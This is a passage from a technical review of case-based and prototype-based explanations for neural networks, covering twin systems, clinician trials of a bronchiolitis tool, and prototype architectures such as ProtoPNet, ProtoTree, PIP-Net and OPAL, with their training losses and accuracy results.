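$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left| f(x_k) - f(x_k^{(i=0)}) \right|,$$

where $x_k^{(i=0)}$ is training case $k$ with feature $i$ set to zero.

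This step can change which patient is retrieved, as the invented risk model with age and lactate shows. On a ward where the average patient is 65 and has a lactate of 2, the sensitivity weights are 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 for age and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for lactate. For the 70-year-old with a lactate of 3, the weighted distance is 3 × 1.95 = 5.85 to a past patient aged 73 with the same lactate, and 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 to one aged 70 with a lactate of 5. The twin therefore retrieves the second past patient, although the model gives the first a score much closer to the present patient's. Rescaling both features so that zero means "average" would fix the problem, but a doctor who sees only the retrieved patient can't tell whether anyone rescaled them.

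*A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) computes new weights for each input by fitting a weighted sum to the model's predictions on altered copies of that input, much as LIME later did. For the risk model, this method would recover the true weights of 0.03 and 0.5. The distances would then be 0.09 and 1.0, and the twin would retrieve the right patient.

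Local weights are most useful when a feature's effect changes from one region of the input space to another. In Nugent and Cunningham's example, blood alcohol rises after the last drink and then falls, so no single weight for time is right throughout. The practical advantage is less clear, because Keane and Kenny report that in comparative tests of twin systems, LIME's weights did not perform appreciably better than those from popular methods, such as sensitivity, that use one set of weights for all inputs.

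Twins can also measure distance using the network's embedding. Keane and Kenny credit this idea to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed it in 1999 for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

Even with good weights, the retrieved case may not show why the network made its prediction, because the network doesn't retrieve that case when it predicts. The weights describe how the prediction responds to small changes, not how the network computes it. Two networks that respond alike near a patient would therefore get the same example even if they computed their predictions very differently. Keane and Kenny require faithful weights for a successful explanation. They also class twin systems as methods that give evidence for an answer after the fact rather than show how the system reached it.

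Sometimes the similar cases even contradict the prediction. Dodge describes an earlier study of a model that predicted reoffending. Each explanation reported how many people in the training data had exactly the same features as the defendant and how many of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these people had the outcome the model predicted. Dodge concludes that showing similar cases is sound only for models that classify by nearest neighbours or in a similar way. By that standard, prototype classifiers do better than twins because they use their similarity scores to make predictions.

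A twin can still help someone find a fault. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieves training images that look like sixes but carry the label 0, so the user can see where the error probably came from. But the same example can also make the error look reasonable. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that participants rated wrong classifications as more correct when they were shown with examples. The examples had no significant effect on trust in the system, which depended on how many errors people saw.

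### The argument from clinicians' own reasoning

Supporters of case-based explanations often say that they suit doctors because doctors think in cases. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Clinicians reason from remembered cases.
2. The model does something similar.
3. An explanation is easier to understand when the model's reasoning resembles the reader's own.
4. Clinicians who understand the explanation more easily make better decisions.

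Bektaş and Gönen state the first premise without citing evidence. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment, but the research they cite is about problem solving in general. Anderson found that people use past cases as models when learning to solve problems, particularly in the early stages, and work by Rouse suggested that experts also rely heavily on past cases. Aamodt and Plaza don't describe any of these findings as coming from clinicians, so the findings make the premise plausible but don't show how often doctors diagnose this way.

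Remembered cases may also be only part of how clinicians reason. Aamodt and Plaza themselves conclude from psychological research that people combine several kinds of knowledge and methods of reasoning. A doctor might recall a similar infant and also know how an infection narrows the airways. Walsh and colleagues add that decisions to admit a child depend on things a stored record may omit, such as whether a bed is free, how far away the family lives and how reliable the parents seem. It is easier to accept that clinicians sometimes reason from remembered cases, but this weaker premise gives less reason to expect that examples will suit them better than other explanations.

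Whether the second premise is true depends on the model. It is false for a twin system, whose network predicts without consulting any case, and partly true for the bronchiolitis tool, which compared each child with earlier patients. A prototype classifier falls between the two. It compares the input with prototypes, but it adds up all the similarity scores, whereas Aamodt and Plaza's physician thinks of one patient and reuses a whole course of treatment. Aamodt and Plaza also assume that important symptoms, rather than hair colour, remind the physician of that patient. The design of a prototype classifier does not guarantee that its similarity scores depend on important features.

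Even if the first two premises were true, the third would not follow, because a familiar kind of explanation might be easier to believe without being easier to understand. Later experiments with clinicians bear more directly on the last two premises than the early trials, which mostly asked people whether they found an explanation convincing or useful.

### The first user trials

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a case-based system that predicted blood-alcohol levels. According to Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, this was the first study to use human subjects to evaluate past cases as explanations. The 37 participants saw predictions with a similar past case, with a rule or with no explanation, and judged how convincing they were. Cases scored significantly better than rules. The trial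 supports the idea that people find cases persuasive, but persuasive explanations aren't necessarily helpful, because they could also make wrong predictions more convincing. Because the trial compared cases with rules, it also provides little evidence about feature importance.

*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a preliminary trial with 12 people in which the system added a text explaining how the two cases differed and a measure of its confidence. When confidence was low, it also showed a case that supported the opposite prediction. These warnings appeared to reduce users' confidence in the system. That may have been the right response if the predictions really were doubtful, so measuring success by users' confidence can make a useful warning look like a failure.

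The group also questioned whether the nearest case makes the best explanation. Among the seven invented patients from the previous section, the one nearest to a new patient aged 75 is the 80-year-old who deteriorated. A sceptical doctor could reply that the 80-year-old was older, so at greater risk. The 60-year-old who deteriorated is a more convincing example, because if a younger patient got worse, an older one is even more likely to. Such a case lies between the patient and the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes. Cummins and Bridge (2006) report in *KLEOR* that, in an earlier experiment by Doyle and colleagues, one expert preferred this kind of case to the nearest one in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest case was identical to the query.

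Doyle's method needed an expert to specify how useful each difference between two cases would be in an argument. Cummins and Bridge developed a method that takes less work. Its simplest version finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, then picks the case from the query's own class that is most similar to that one. For the new patient, these are the 42-year-old and the 60-year-old. Cummins and Bridge asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction about blood alcohol. Twenty-seven preferred the case from this version and two preferred the case from Doyle's method. All the predictions were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether marginal cases also make wrong predictions more convincing. Cummins and Bridge aimed to justify the system's answer, which they distinguish from showing how the system found it.

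The bronchiolitis tool applied these ideas at the Kern Medical Center, a hospital in California. For each child, it gave a recommendation, a past patient chosen to support it, a text comparing the two children and a statement of confidence. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that this kind of explanation made the system more useful to practitioners. Walsh and colleagues describe 12 clinicians rating the tool's output for 109 patients, so the figure of 106 domain experts that Gates and Leake report for one of the studies is more likely to be the number of patients' cases.

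In another study, 14 experts judged whether the nearest case or a more marginal one better explained the system's decision. According to the summary in *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson), participants favoured marginal cases for bronchiolitis, but not for blood alcohol or an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues suspected that bronchiolitis is more complex, which makes it harder to see whether a difference between two children strengthens or weakens the argument. The blood alcohol result also fits poorly with the earlier preference for marginal cases, and none of these studies is large enough to settle the question.

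Walsh and colleagues then examined whether clinicians agreed about the tool. The 12 clinicians who treated the children rated its output, and so did two paediatric emergency physicians who had published research on bronchiolitis. Agreement is measured here by kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

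| Who was compared | Kappa for the recommendation | Kappa for the usefulness of the past case |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians and first expert | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Treating clinicians and second expert | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| The two experts | 0.56 | −0.01 |

The treating clinicians and the first expert agreed 89.2% of the time about the past case, but chance alone would have produced 83.0% agreement. The two experts agreed moderately about whether the recommendation was right, but no more than expected by chance about whether the example was useful. They worked from written records and had not seen the children, which may have lowered agreement. But when one of them reviewed the records without the tool's output, the expert's decision matched the treating clinician's for 93 of the 109 children, so the use of records probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

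The treating clinicians consistently gave the tool higher scores than the experts did. This may be because examples help generalists more than specialists, as Walsh and colleagues suggest, or because the specialists were better at spotting poor comparisons. The sample output contains one such comparison, where the text mentions the present infant's lower heart rate after treatment although the table above it gives 129 for both infants.

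To keep the tool from influencing care, the researchers withheld its output until each clinician's next shift. Clinicians therefore rated the explanations after deciding whether to admit the child, and their ratings do not show whether seeing the explanations earlier would have led to better decisions.

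## How a neural network learns its own prototypes

The selection methods described earlier pick prototypes to suit a distance that someone has already chosen. A neural network can learn the distance and the prototypes together. During training, it adjusts its embedding, which determines which inputs count as close, and moves a set of prototypes among the embedded inputs. It bases every prediction on the embedded input's distances to these prototypes, so an explanation can show the prototypes the network used.

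### Whole-image prototypes and a decoder

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early network of this kind for handwritten digits. The network reduces each 784-pixel image to an embedding of 40 numbers and measures the squared distance from that embedding to each of 15 prototypes. A table of learned weights turns the 15 distances into a score for each digit.

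A prototype in this network is only a list of 40 numbers, so nobody can look at it directly. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder, a second network that turns embeddings back into images, and used it to draw each prototype. Training minimises four penalties at once. One is for wrong classifications, one is for poor redrawings of the training images, and two tie the $m$ prototypes $p_j$ to the $n$ training images:

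$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - h(x_i)\rVert_2^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert h(x_i) - p_j\rVert_2^2.$$

$R_1$ is small when every prototype lies near some training image, and $R_2$ is small when every training image lies near some prototype. Li and colleagues tested both on computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like cars. Without $R_2$, some prototypes looked alike and parts of the data were unrepresented.

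The prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The network classified 99.22% of the digit test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. On the car images it scored 93.5%, compared with 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of only 154.

The decoder is the weak part. All the car prototypes came out in the same average colour, which shows that the network ignores colour when it judges the angle. But the decoder generated these pictures, so they don't show actual cars from the data. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that decoders of this kind also fail to produce realistic pictures when the training images are ordinary photographs.

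### From image patches to class scores

Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. Their network, ProtoPNet, is the model for most later work on learned prototypes. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and gave each species ten part-prototypes, or 2,000 in total. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

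1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, so the photograph becomes 49 patch embeddings.
2. The network computes the squared distance from every patch embedding to every prototype.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
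4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This score measures how strongly the part appears somewhere in the photograph.
5. A linear layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its embedding also depends on pixels outside that square. To show a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph the prototype came from, and draw a box around the top 5% of values.

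For a squared distance $d^2$, the similarity score is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives these scores:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

The score falls steeply as the distance increases from zero. A squared distance of 0.01 halves the score, while an increase from 1 to 4 lowers it by only half a point. A few very close matches can therefore determine the total.

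Suppose there are two species, cardinals and jays, with two prototypes each. In a photograph of a cardinal, the nearest patches lie at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.1 from the two cardinal prototypes and at 1 from both jay prototypes. If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the cardinal gets 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0 points and the jay gets 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. In a trained network the weights differ slightly from 1. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a woodpecker's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype, and multiplying this by the weight of 1.180 gives 7.669 points.

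### The cluster and separation losses

ProtoPNet trains in three stages, which can repeat several times. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It minimises the usual penalty for wrong classifications plus two further terms, each multiplied by a constant that sets its importance:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}}\;\min_{z}\;\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\;\min_{z}\;\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2.$$

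Here $z$ runs over the 49 patch embeddings of training image $i$. The cluster loss, Clst, is low when each image has a patch close to a prototype of the right species. The separation loss, Sep, is low when all patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The cardinal photograph adds 0.01 to the sum in the cluster loss and −1 to the sum in the separation loss. If training pushes the nearest jay prototype out to a squared distance of 2, the −1 becomes −2 and the total penalty falls.

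The linear layer stays fixed during this stage. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so the cardinal's total is 7.0 − 0.7 = 6.3 and the jay's is 1.4 − 3.5 = −2.1. If a cardinal patch came too close to a jay prototype, the cardinal's score would fall. Because the weights can't change to compensate, training has to move the embeddings apart.

Both losses depend only on the nearest prototype, so they don't prevent several prototypes of one species from matching the same part of the bird, or the sky behind it. Later researchers found that this happens.

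### Projection

After the first stage, a prototype can still be a list of numbers that matches no real patch. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same species. The network then calculates with the exact embedding of a patch that people can look at, so ProtoPNet needs no decoder.

Moving a prototype changes the similarity scores, so projection could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged under certain conditions. Every species must have the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest. The image patch nearest to each prototype before projection must still be the nearest afterwards. Each prototype may also move only a limited fraction of its distance from that patch, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the limit. With $\delta = 0.5$, prototypes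 of the correct species may move up to 22% of that distance, which must itself be no more than 0.71, and other prototypes may move slightly less than 18%. The correct species' score can then fall by at most

$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other species' score can rise by more than $\Delta$. If the correct species leads by at least $2\Delta$, it still wins.

With ten prototypes per species and $\delta = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is 8.1 and the required lead is 16.2 points. No choice of $\delta$ brings the required lead below 13.9. In the woodpecker example, the correct species leads a similar one by 15.9 points, slightly less than 16.2. Even with a larger lead, the theorem wouldn't strictly apply there because the weights are not exactly 1 and 0. The proof shows that small moves are harmless for confident predictions, but whether projection is harmless in a particular network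 has to be measured.

Measurements mostly suggest that projection does little harm to accuracy. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) trained a different design on the same bird images. Their prototypes ended up on average only 0.002 from the nearest training patch, and projection changed accuracy only from 82.19% to 82.20%. However, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) report in *This Looks Better than That* that projection may lower accuracy early in training and that the loss stabilises over time, so they check accuracy both before and after projection when deciding whether to stop training.

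### Fitting the last layer

The third stage keeps the embedding and the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights of the linear layer. The weights between each prototype and the species it doesn't belong to start at −0.5, and a penalty on their size pushes them towards 0. Chen and colleagues want these weights near zero so that the network relies less on reasoning by elimination, in which it assigns a bird to one species because the bird has a part that is not typical of another. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

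### Accuracy on birds and cars in the first tests

Chen and colleagues trained six convolutional networks on cropped bird photographs, with and without the prototype layer. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

| Network | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
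| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototypes helped the two weakest networks and lowered the scores of the others by up to 3.5 points. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points.

Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on the cropped birds and 91.4% on the cars, close to the best networks of the time. The combined network's predictions can still be explained as sums of similarities, but a reader would have three times as many prototypes to check. Single ProtoPNets were less accurate on uncropped photographs, scoring between 72.7% and 75.7%.

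### Sharing prototypes between classes

Two thousand prototypes are too many for anyone to study, and many of them duplicate each other across species. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers both have yellow feathers, for example, but ProtoPNet has to learn yellow feathers separately for each. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which all 200 species share a pool of 202 prototypes.

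Each species has a few slots for prototypes from the pool. At the start of training, every prototype has the same probability of filling a given slot, about 0.005. Training gradually raises the probability of one prototype in each slot to nearly 1. A further penalty makes it less likely that the same prototype fills two of a species' slots. Projection then searches the training images of all the species that share a prototype. On a ResNet-34, ProtoPool classified 80.3% of birds correctly with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655.

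ProtoPool also changes the similarity score, because a prototype of plain sky can get a high maximum score even though it matches nearly every patch of a photograph. Its focal similarity subtracts the average score over all patches from the highest score. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so its focal similarity is 5.58. A sky prototype with the same maximum and an average of 5.5 would have a focal similarity of only 0.6.

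### Arranging prototypes in a tree

Sharing shrinks the list of prototypes, but a reader still has to add up many scores to follow one prediction. ProtoTree, the design by Nauta and colleagues, replaces the sum with a series of yes-or-no decisions. Every branching point of the tree holds one prototype, and the network treats

$$p = \exp(-d)$$

as the probability that the part is present, where $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch. During training, an image goes down both branches, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, so that the network can learn by gradual adjustment. Each endpoint of the tree holds a probability for every species.

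After training, the user can follow a single path through the tree. A distance below 0.69 gives a probability above 0.5 and sends the image down the "present" branch. On the birds, a path had about eight prototypes on average and never more than nine. Following only the most probable path gave 82.19% accuracy, almost identical to the whole tree's. With about 202 prototypes, ProtoTree scored three points more than ProtoPNet's 79.2%. Some of that lead may come from Nauta and colleagues starting with a larger network already trained on photographs of plants and animals. On the cars, where both networks had first been trained on general photographs, the lead was only half a point.

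The tree's weakness is that it can classify an image mainly by the features it lacks. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a sparrow because the bird has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other species also lack these. But following the path through the tree can expose bad evidence. One ProtoTree separated gray catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them.

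### Giving each prototype one meaning

A prototype is little help if it matches a beak in one photograph and a twig in the next. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) aims to prevent this by first training the network to recognise recurring parts without class labels. The prototypes' scores at each patch sum to 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can match the others only weakly. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version with 768 prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, the network keeps each prototype's highest score across the image.

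The weights in PIP-Net's linear layer can't be negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract any, and training sets most of the weights to zero. A list of the prototypes with non-zero weights therefore accounts for a class's score exactly. In ProtoPNet, every prototype slightly influences every class, as *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out, so a short list leaves out some of the score. If an image contains none of the prototypes on PIP-Net's list, every class scores close to zero, and the network can abstain. AIX Group, the research group behind PIP-Net, lists this as an advantage for unfamiliar data.

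PIP-Net loses the exact link between a prototype and a real patch, because each prototype is one entry in the embedding vector rather than a point that can be projected onto a training patch. To show what the entry means, the designer has to display patches that give it a high value, but these patches aren't used in the calculation. *Personalized Interpretability (2025)*, which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often come across parts that don't correspond to a clear concept.

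### Prototypes that repeat each other

*Diverse by Design* (2026) shows what can happen when the losses don't encourage variety. Five of the ProtoPNet prototypes for the American goldfinch were on the background and two were on the wing. In 2025, Zhu, Fan and colleagues still described repetition as the usual result in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. *Diverse by Design* spreads the prototypes out by linking them to separate attention heads, parts of a network that each learn to detect different features. This method reached 81.57% on the birds.

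*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes fixed and trains only the convolutional network. Carretero and colleagues see learning prototypes as difficult because the prototypes must follow an embedding that is itself changing. In OPAL, each class has five prototypes at fixed positions in the embedding, which makes 1,000 for 200 bird species. The prototypes compete at every patch, as in PIP-Net, and the network records the highest value of each. It predicts the class whose five values have the largest sum. Training needs one stage, with no cluster loss, separation loss or projection. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition, the prototypes became more repetitive.

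### Deformable parts and vision transformers

A ProtoPNet prototype has a rigid shape, but birds turn their heads and spread their wings. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, 2025) builds each prototype from several smaller parts that can shift relative to each other from one image to the next, so the network can represent a pose, such as a head turned back over a wing. But the added flexibility may not improve accuracy much. When Willard and colleagues gave both kinds of prototype the same computing time on a ResNet-50, rigid ones reached 86.4% accuracy on uncropped birds and deformable ones 85.5%. Deformable prototypes have more settings to adjust and took longer to reach their best results, so the time limit may have put them at a disadvantage.

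Prototype matches are harder to interpret in vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and repeatedly exchange information between all of them. With squares 16 pixels wide, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patch embeddings instead of 49, and a designer can compare them with prototypes in the same way. But each embedding may contain information from anywhere in the photograph, so a close match is weaker evidence of what that square contains. *ProtoQuant* (2026) tests part-prototypes on both vision transformers and convolutional networks, and on ImageNet-1K, a general image collection with 1,000 classes. OPAL so far works only with convolutional networks, because it relies on each embedding staying tied to one place in the image.

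### Better training, and accuracy by 2026

With so many designs, it was hard to tell whether accuracy rose because of new ideas or because researchers tuned their networks more carefully. Willard and colleagues built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, to find out. They kept the original ProtoPNet but replaced squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

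$$\cos(z,p) = \frac{z \cdot p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

Willard and colleagues then spent 12 days of computing time per network on an automatic search for good settings, such as the number of prototypes and the weights of the two losses. On all six networks, the first settings tried with cosine similarity beat the best settings found with ordinary distance. On a ResNet-50, the best model classified 87.0% of uncropped birds correctly, compared with 81.1% for the original ProtoPNet. The 87.0% is somewhat inflated because they picked that model by its test results, as many earlier papers had done. The model they picked using separate data scored 86.4%, the same as the published figure for Deformable ProtoPNet. Much of the progress credited to new designs may therefore have come from cosine similarity and better tuning.

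The same kind of search can improve the prototypes themselves. Willard and colleagues scored prototypes on how few there were, how consistently each matched the same body part and how well they withstood slight noise in the image. When the search optimized both this score and accuracy, the score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. They caution that the score captures only some of the desirable qualities of prototypes.

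By 2026, prototypes no longer had to cost accuracy on these image collections. Carretero and colleagues compared OPAL with the same network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, without prototypes:

| Images | Without prototypes | With OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Car models | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Dog breeds | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% |

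Across nine networks and five collections, OPAL matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons and never fell more than one point behind. The largest gains may be inflated, because Carretero and colleagues trained every network with the same short recipe, which may have suited some of the plain ones badly. On cars, for example, OPAL raised a ResNet-50 from 71.9% to 84.3%, but Chen and colleagues had already cited 91.3% for another network without prototypes in their own comparison. A design's performance can also depend on the collection. On the same ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net matches the plain network on birds but falls 4.5 points behind on dog breeds.

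### Adding prototypes to a network that is already trained

All the designs above require training a new network. A hospital or company with a working model may not want to replace it, and some recent methods add prototypes to the existing model instead. In many networks, the last step multiplies each number in the embedding, called a channel, by a weight and adds up the results. These methods rely on the fact that rotating the embedding and the weights together doesn't change this sum.

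Suppose an embedding has two channels, both equal to 1, and a class has weights of 2 and 1 for them. The class's score is 2 + 1 = 3. Rotating both the embedding and the weights by 45 degrees changes the channels to 1.41 and 0 and the weights to 2.12 and −0.71, but the score is still 1.41 × 2.12 + 0 = 3. The rotation moves evidence that was split between two channels into one, which is easier to illustrate with a picture.

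*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) searches for a rotation that makes the channels as pure as possible. Purity is a channel's strongest value divided by the length of the whole embedding at that spot. In the example, purity rises from 0.71 to 1. ProDG then illustrates each channel without using any training data, which could help where privacy rules restrict access to the data. It adjusts the text input of an image generator until its pictures strongly activate the chosen channel and few others. To explain a prediction, ProDG finds the channels that contributed most and shows their pictures. Accuracy is unchanged, for example at 76.0% on birds with a ResNet-34.

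*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala et al., 2026) uses a similar rotation for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. It looks for channels that respond to small, compact regions and illustrates each with patches from training images. The underlying network keeps its score of 85.70%, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Two segmentation networks with built-in prototypes scored about 72%, almost six points less than the plain network they were based on. The rotation takes about an hour to learn, but it works only if the network's last step is a weighted sum.

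ProDG and PiPS leave the network's accuracy unchanged, but they don't make comparison with prototypes part of the prediction. Deleting a prototype from ProtoPNet removes its contribution to the class score, whereas deleting every picture that ProDG or PiPS displays leaves the network's outputs the same. ProDG's pictures also don't come from real cases, so they are prototypes only in a loose sense.

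Any rotation preserves the predictions, including rotations that divide the evidence quite differently, so unchanged accuracy can't show that the chosen division is the right one. ProDG is, as Borycki and colleagues say, absolutely faithful to the classifier's original predictions, but this doesn't establish that a generated picture shows what a channel responds to in a real photograph. ProDG also treats negative channel values as zero when it ranks contributions, so the contributions it lists may not add up to the class score.

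Carretero and colleagues also object that a network trained without prototypes may have learned features that don't correspond to recognisable parts, and that a method that leaves the network frozen can't improve those features. Ratings of PiPS by 26 people are compatible with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the resemblance between its prototypes and the images at 3.15 on average, barely above the midpoint. They gave higher ratings, about 3.6, for whether they could see the prototype's feature in the image at all.

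In a test of ProDG, participants had to distinguish explanations based on the most strongly activated classes from explanations based on random classes, and they succeeded 73% of the time on ImageNet. But ProDG starts its search for pictures from the names of the classes, so people could sometimes succeed just by matching a picture of a tortoise to a photograph of one. The result shows that the pictures are recognisable, which is easier to achieve than showing why the network made its prediction.

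One advantage of these methods over built-in prototypes is that they describe the model already in use. Training a ProtoPNet to replace that model would give a better explanation, but it would explain the ProtoPNet rather than the original model.

### Time series, text and tabular records

The design carries over most easily to sequential data, because a stretch of a sequence can take the place of an image patch. For a heart trace, the encoder would produce one embedding per short window, and the highest similarity between a typical waveform and any window would show how strongly that waveform appears in the trace. Nauta and colleagues suggested wave patterns in sensor data as a next use for ProtoTree, and Rymarczyk and colleagues list prototype networks for time series and other sequences. In text, a prototype can stand for a sentence or a longer passage. *This looks like what?* (2025),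 a survey of part-prototype models, includes a model that predicts responses to emails.

A table of patient records has no patches, so the simplest prototype network gives each record a single embedding and compares it with whole-patient prototypes, as Li and colleagues did with digits. This removes the step that takes the maximum over patches. Projection replaces each prototype with the embedding of a real patient, whose record a doctor could open. Part-prototypes are harder to define. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, so the network would have to learn which columns form a part. The on-off switches in the Bayesian Case Model already do something similar by selecting the features that matter for each cluster.

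## Prototypes as the explanation of one prediction

A network with built-in prototypes computes each class score as a sum, so an explanation of its prediction can show the terms in that sum. There may be thousands of terms, but designers usually show only a few, and those few can be consistent with more than one prediction.

### What the explanation contains

Chen and colleagues present the explanation as a score sheet with one row per prototype. In the earlier woodpecker example, the first row for the red-bellied woodpecker has five parts:

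- the photograph, with a box around the patch that matched best, which is the bird's head
- the prototype, another woodpecker's head, and the training photograph it came from
- the similarity score, 6.499
- the weight that connects the prototype to the species, 1.180
- the product of the two, 7.669 points.

The second row matches the bird's wing to a prototype wing, with a similarity of 4.392. The points from all the rows add up to the score for red-bellied woodpeckers, and every other species has its own score sheet.

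Readers need the weight as well as the similarity, because a close match contributes little to the prediction if its weight is small. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) therefore ranks prototypes by the product of the two. Its network ties each prototype to one channel of the input data, so the ranking also shows which channels contributed most to the prediction.

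### Which questions the score sheet answers

The score sheet explains a class's score using the same numbers the network used to compute it. Even so, the box may mark the wrong region of the photograph.

The designer has to show a second score sheet to explain why the network didn't choose another class. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head has a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype head for that species and 1.447 to the one for Brewer's sparrow. A reader needs both rows to see that the head helped to separate the two species.

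The score sheet is less helpful for working out what would have changed the output. A reader can calculate that the woodpecker score would fall by 7.669 points if the head no longer matched at all. But the sheet doesn't show which change to the photograph would have that effect, or whether it would also alter other similarities. To find out, someone has to edit the photograph and run the network again.

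A tree of prototypes gives a more direct answer. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, suggest starting at the endpoint for the other species and tracing back up to the branching point that sent the image elsewhere. The prototype there would have had to be present, or absent, for the tree to choose the other species. They also cite tests by Hase and Bansal in which prototypes helped people predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. Those prototypes were whole texts or table records, so the result may not hold for image patches.

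As in the bronchiolitis example, a similarity score doesn't show how two cases are alike. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) addresses this by highlighting the important features that a case shares with its nearest prototype. It selects them using feature importance scores, so the highlighting is only as faithful as those scores.

### The penguin example

A reader will rarely see the whole score sheet. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented network to show what can go wrong with a shortened one. The network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The table names them only to help the reader, since a real network's prototypes have no names.

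| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

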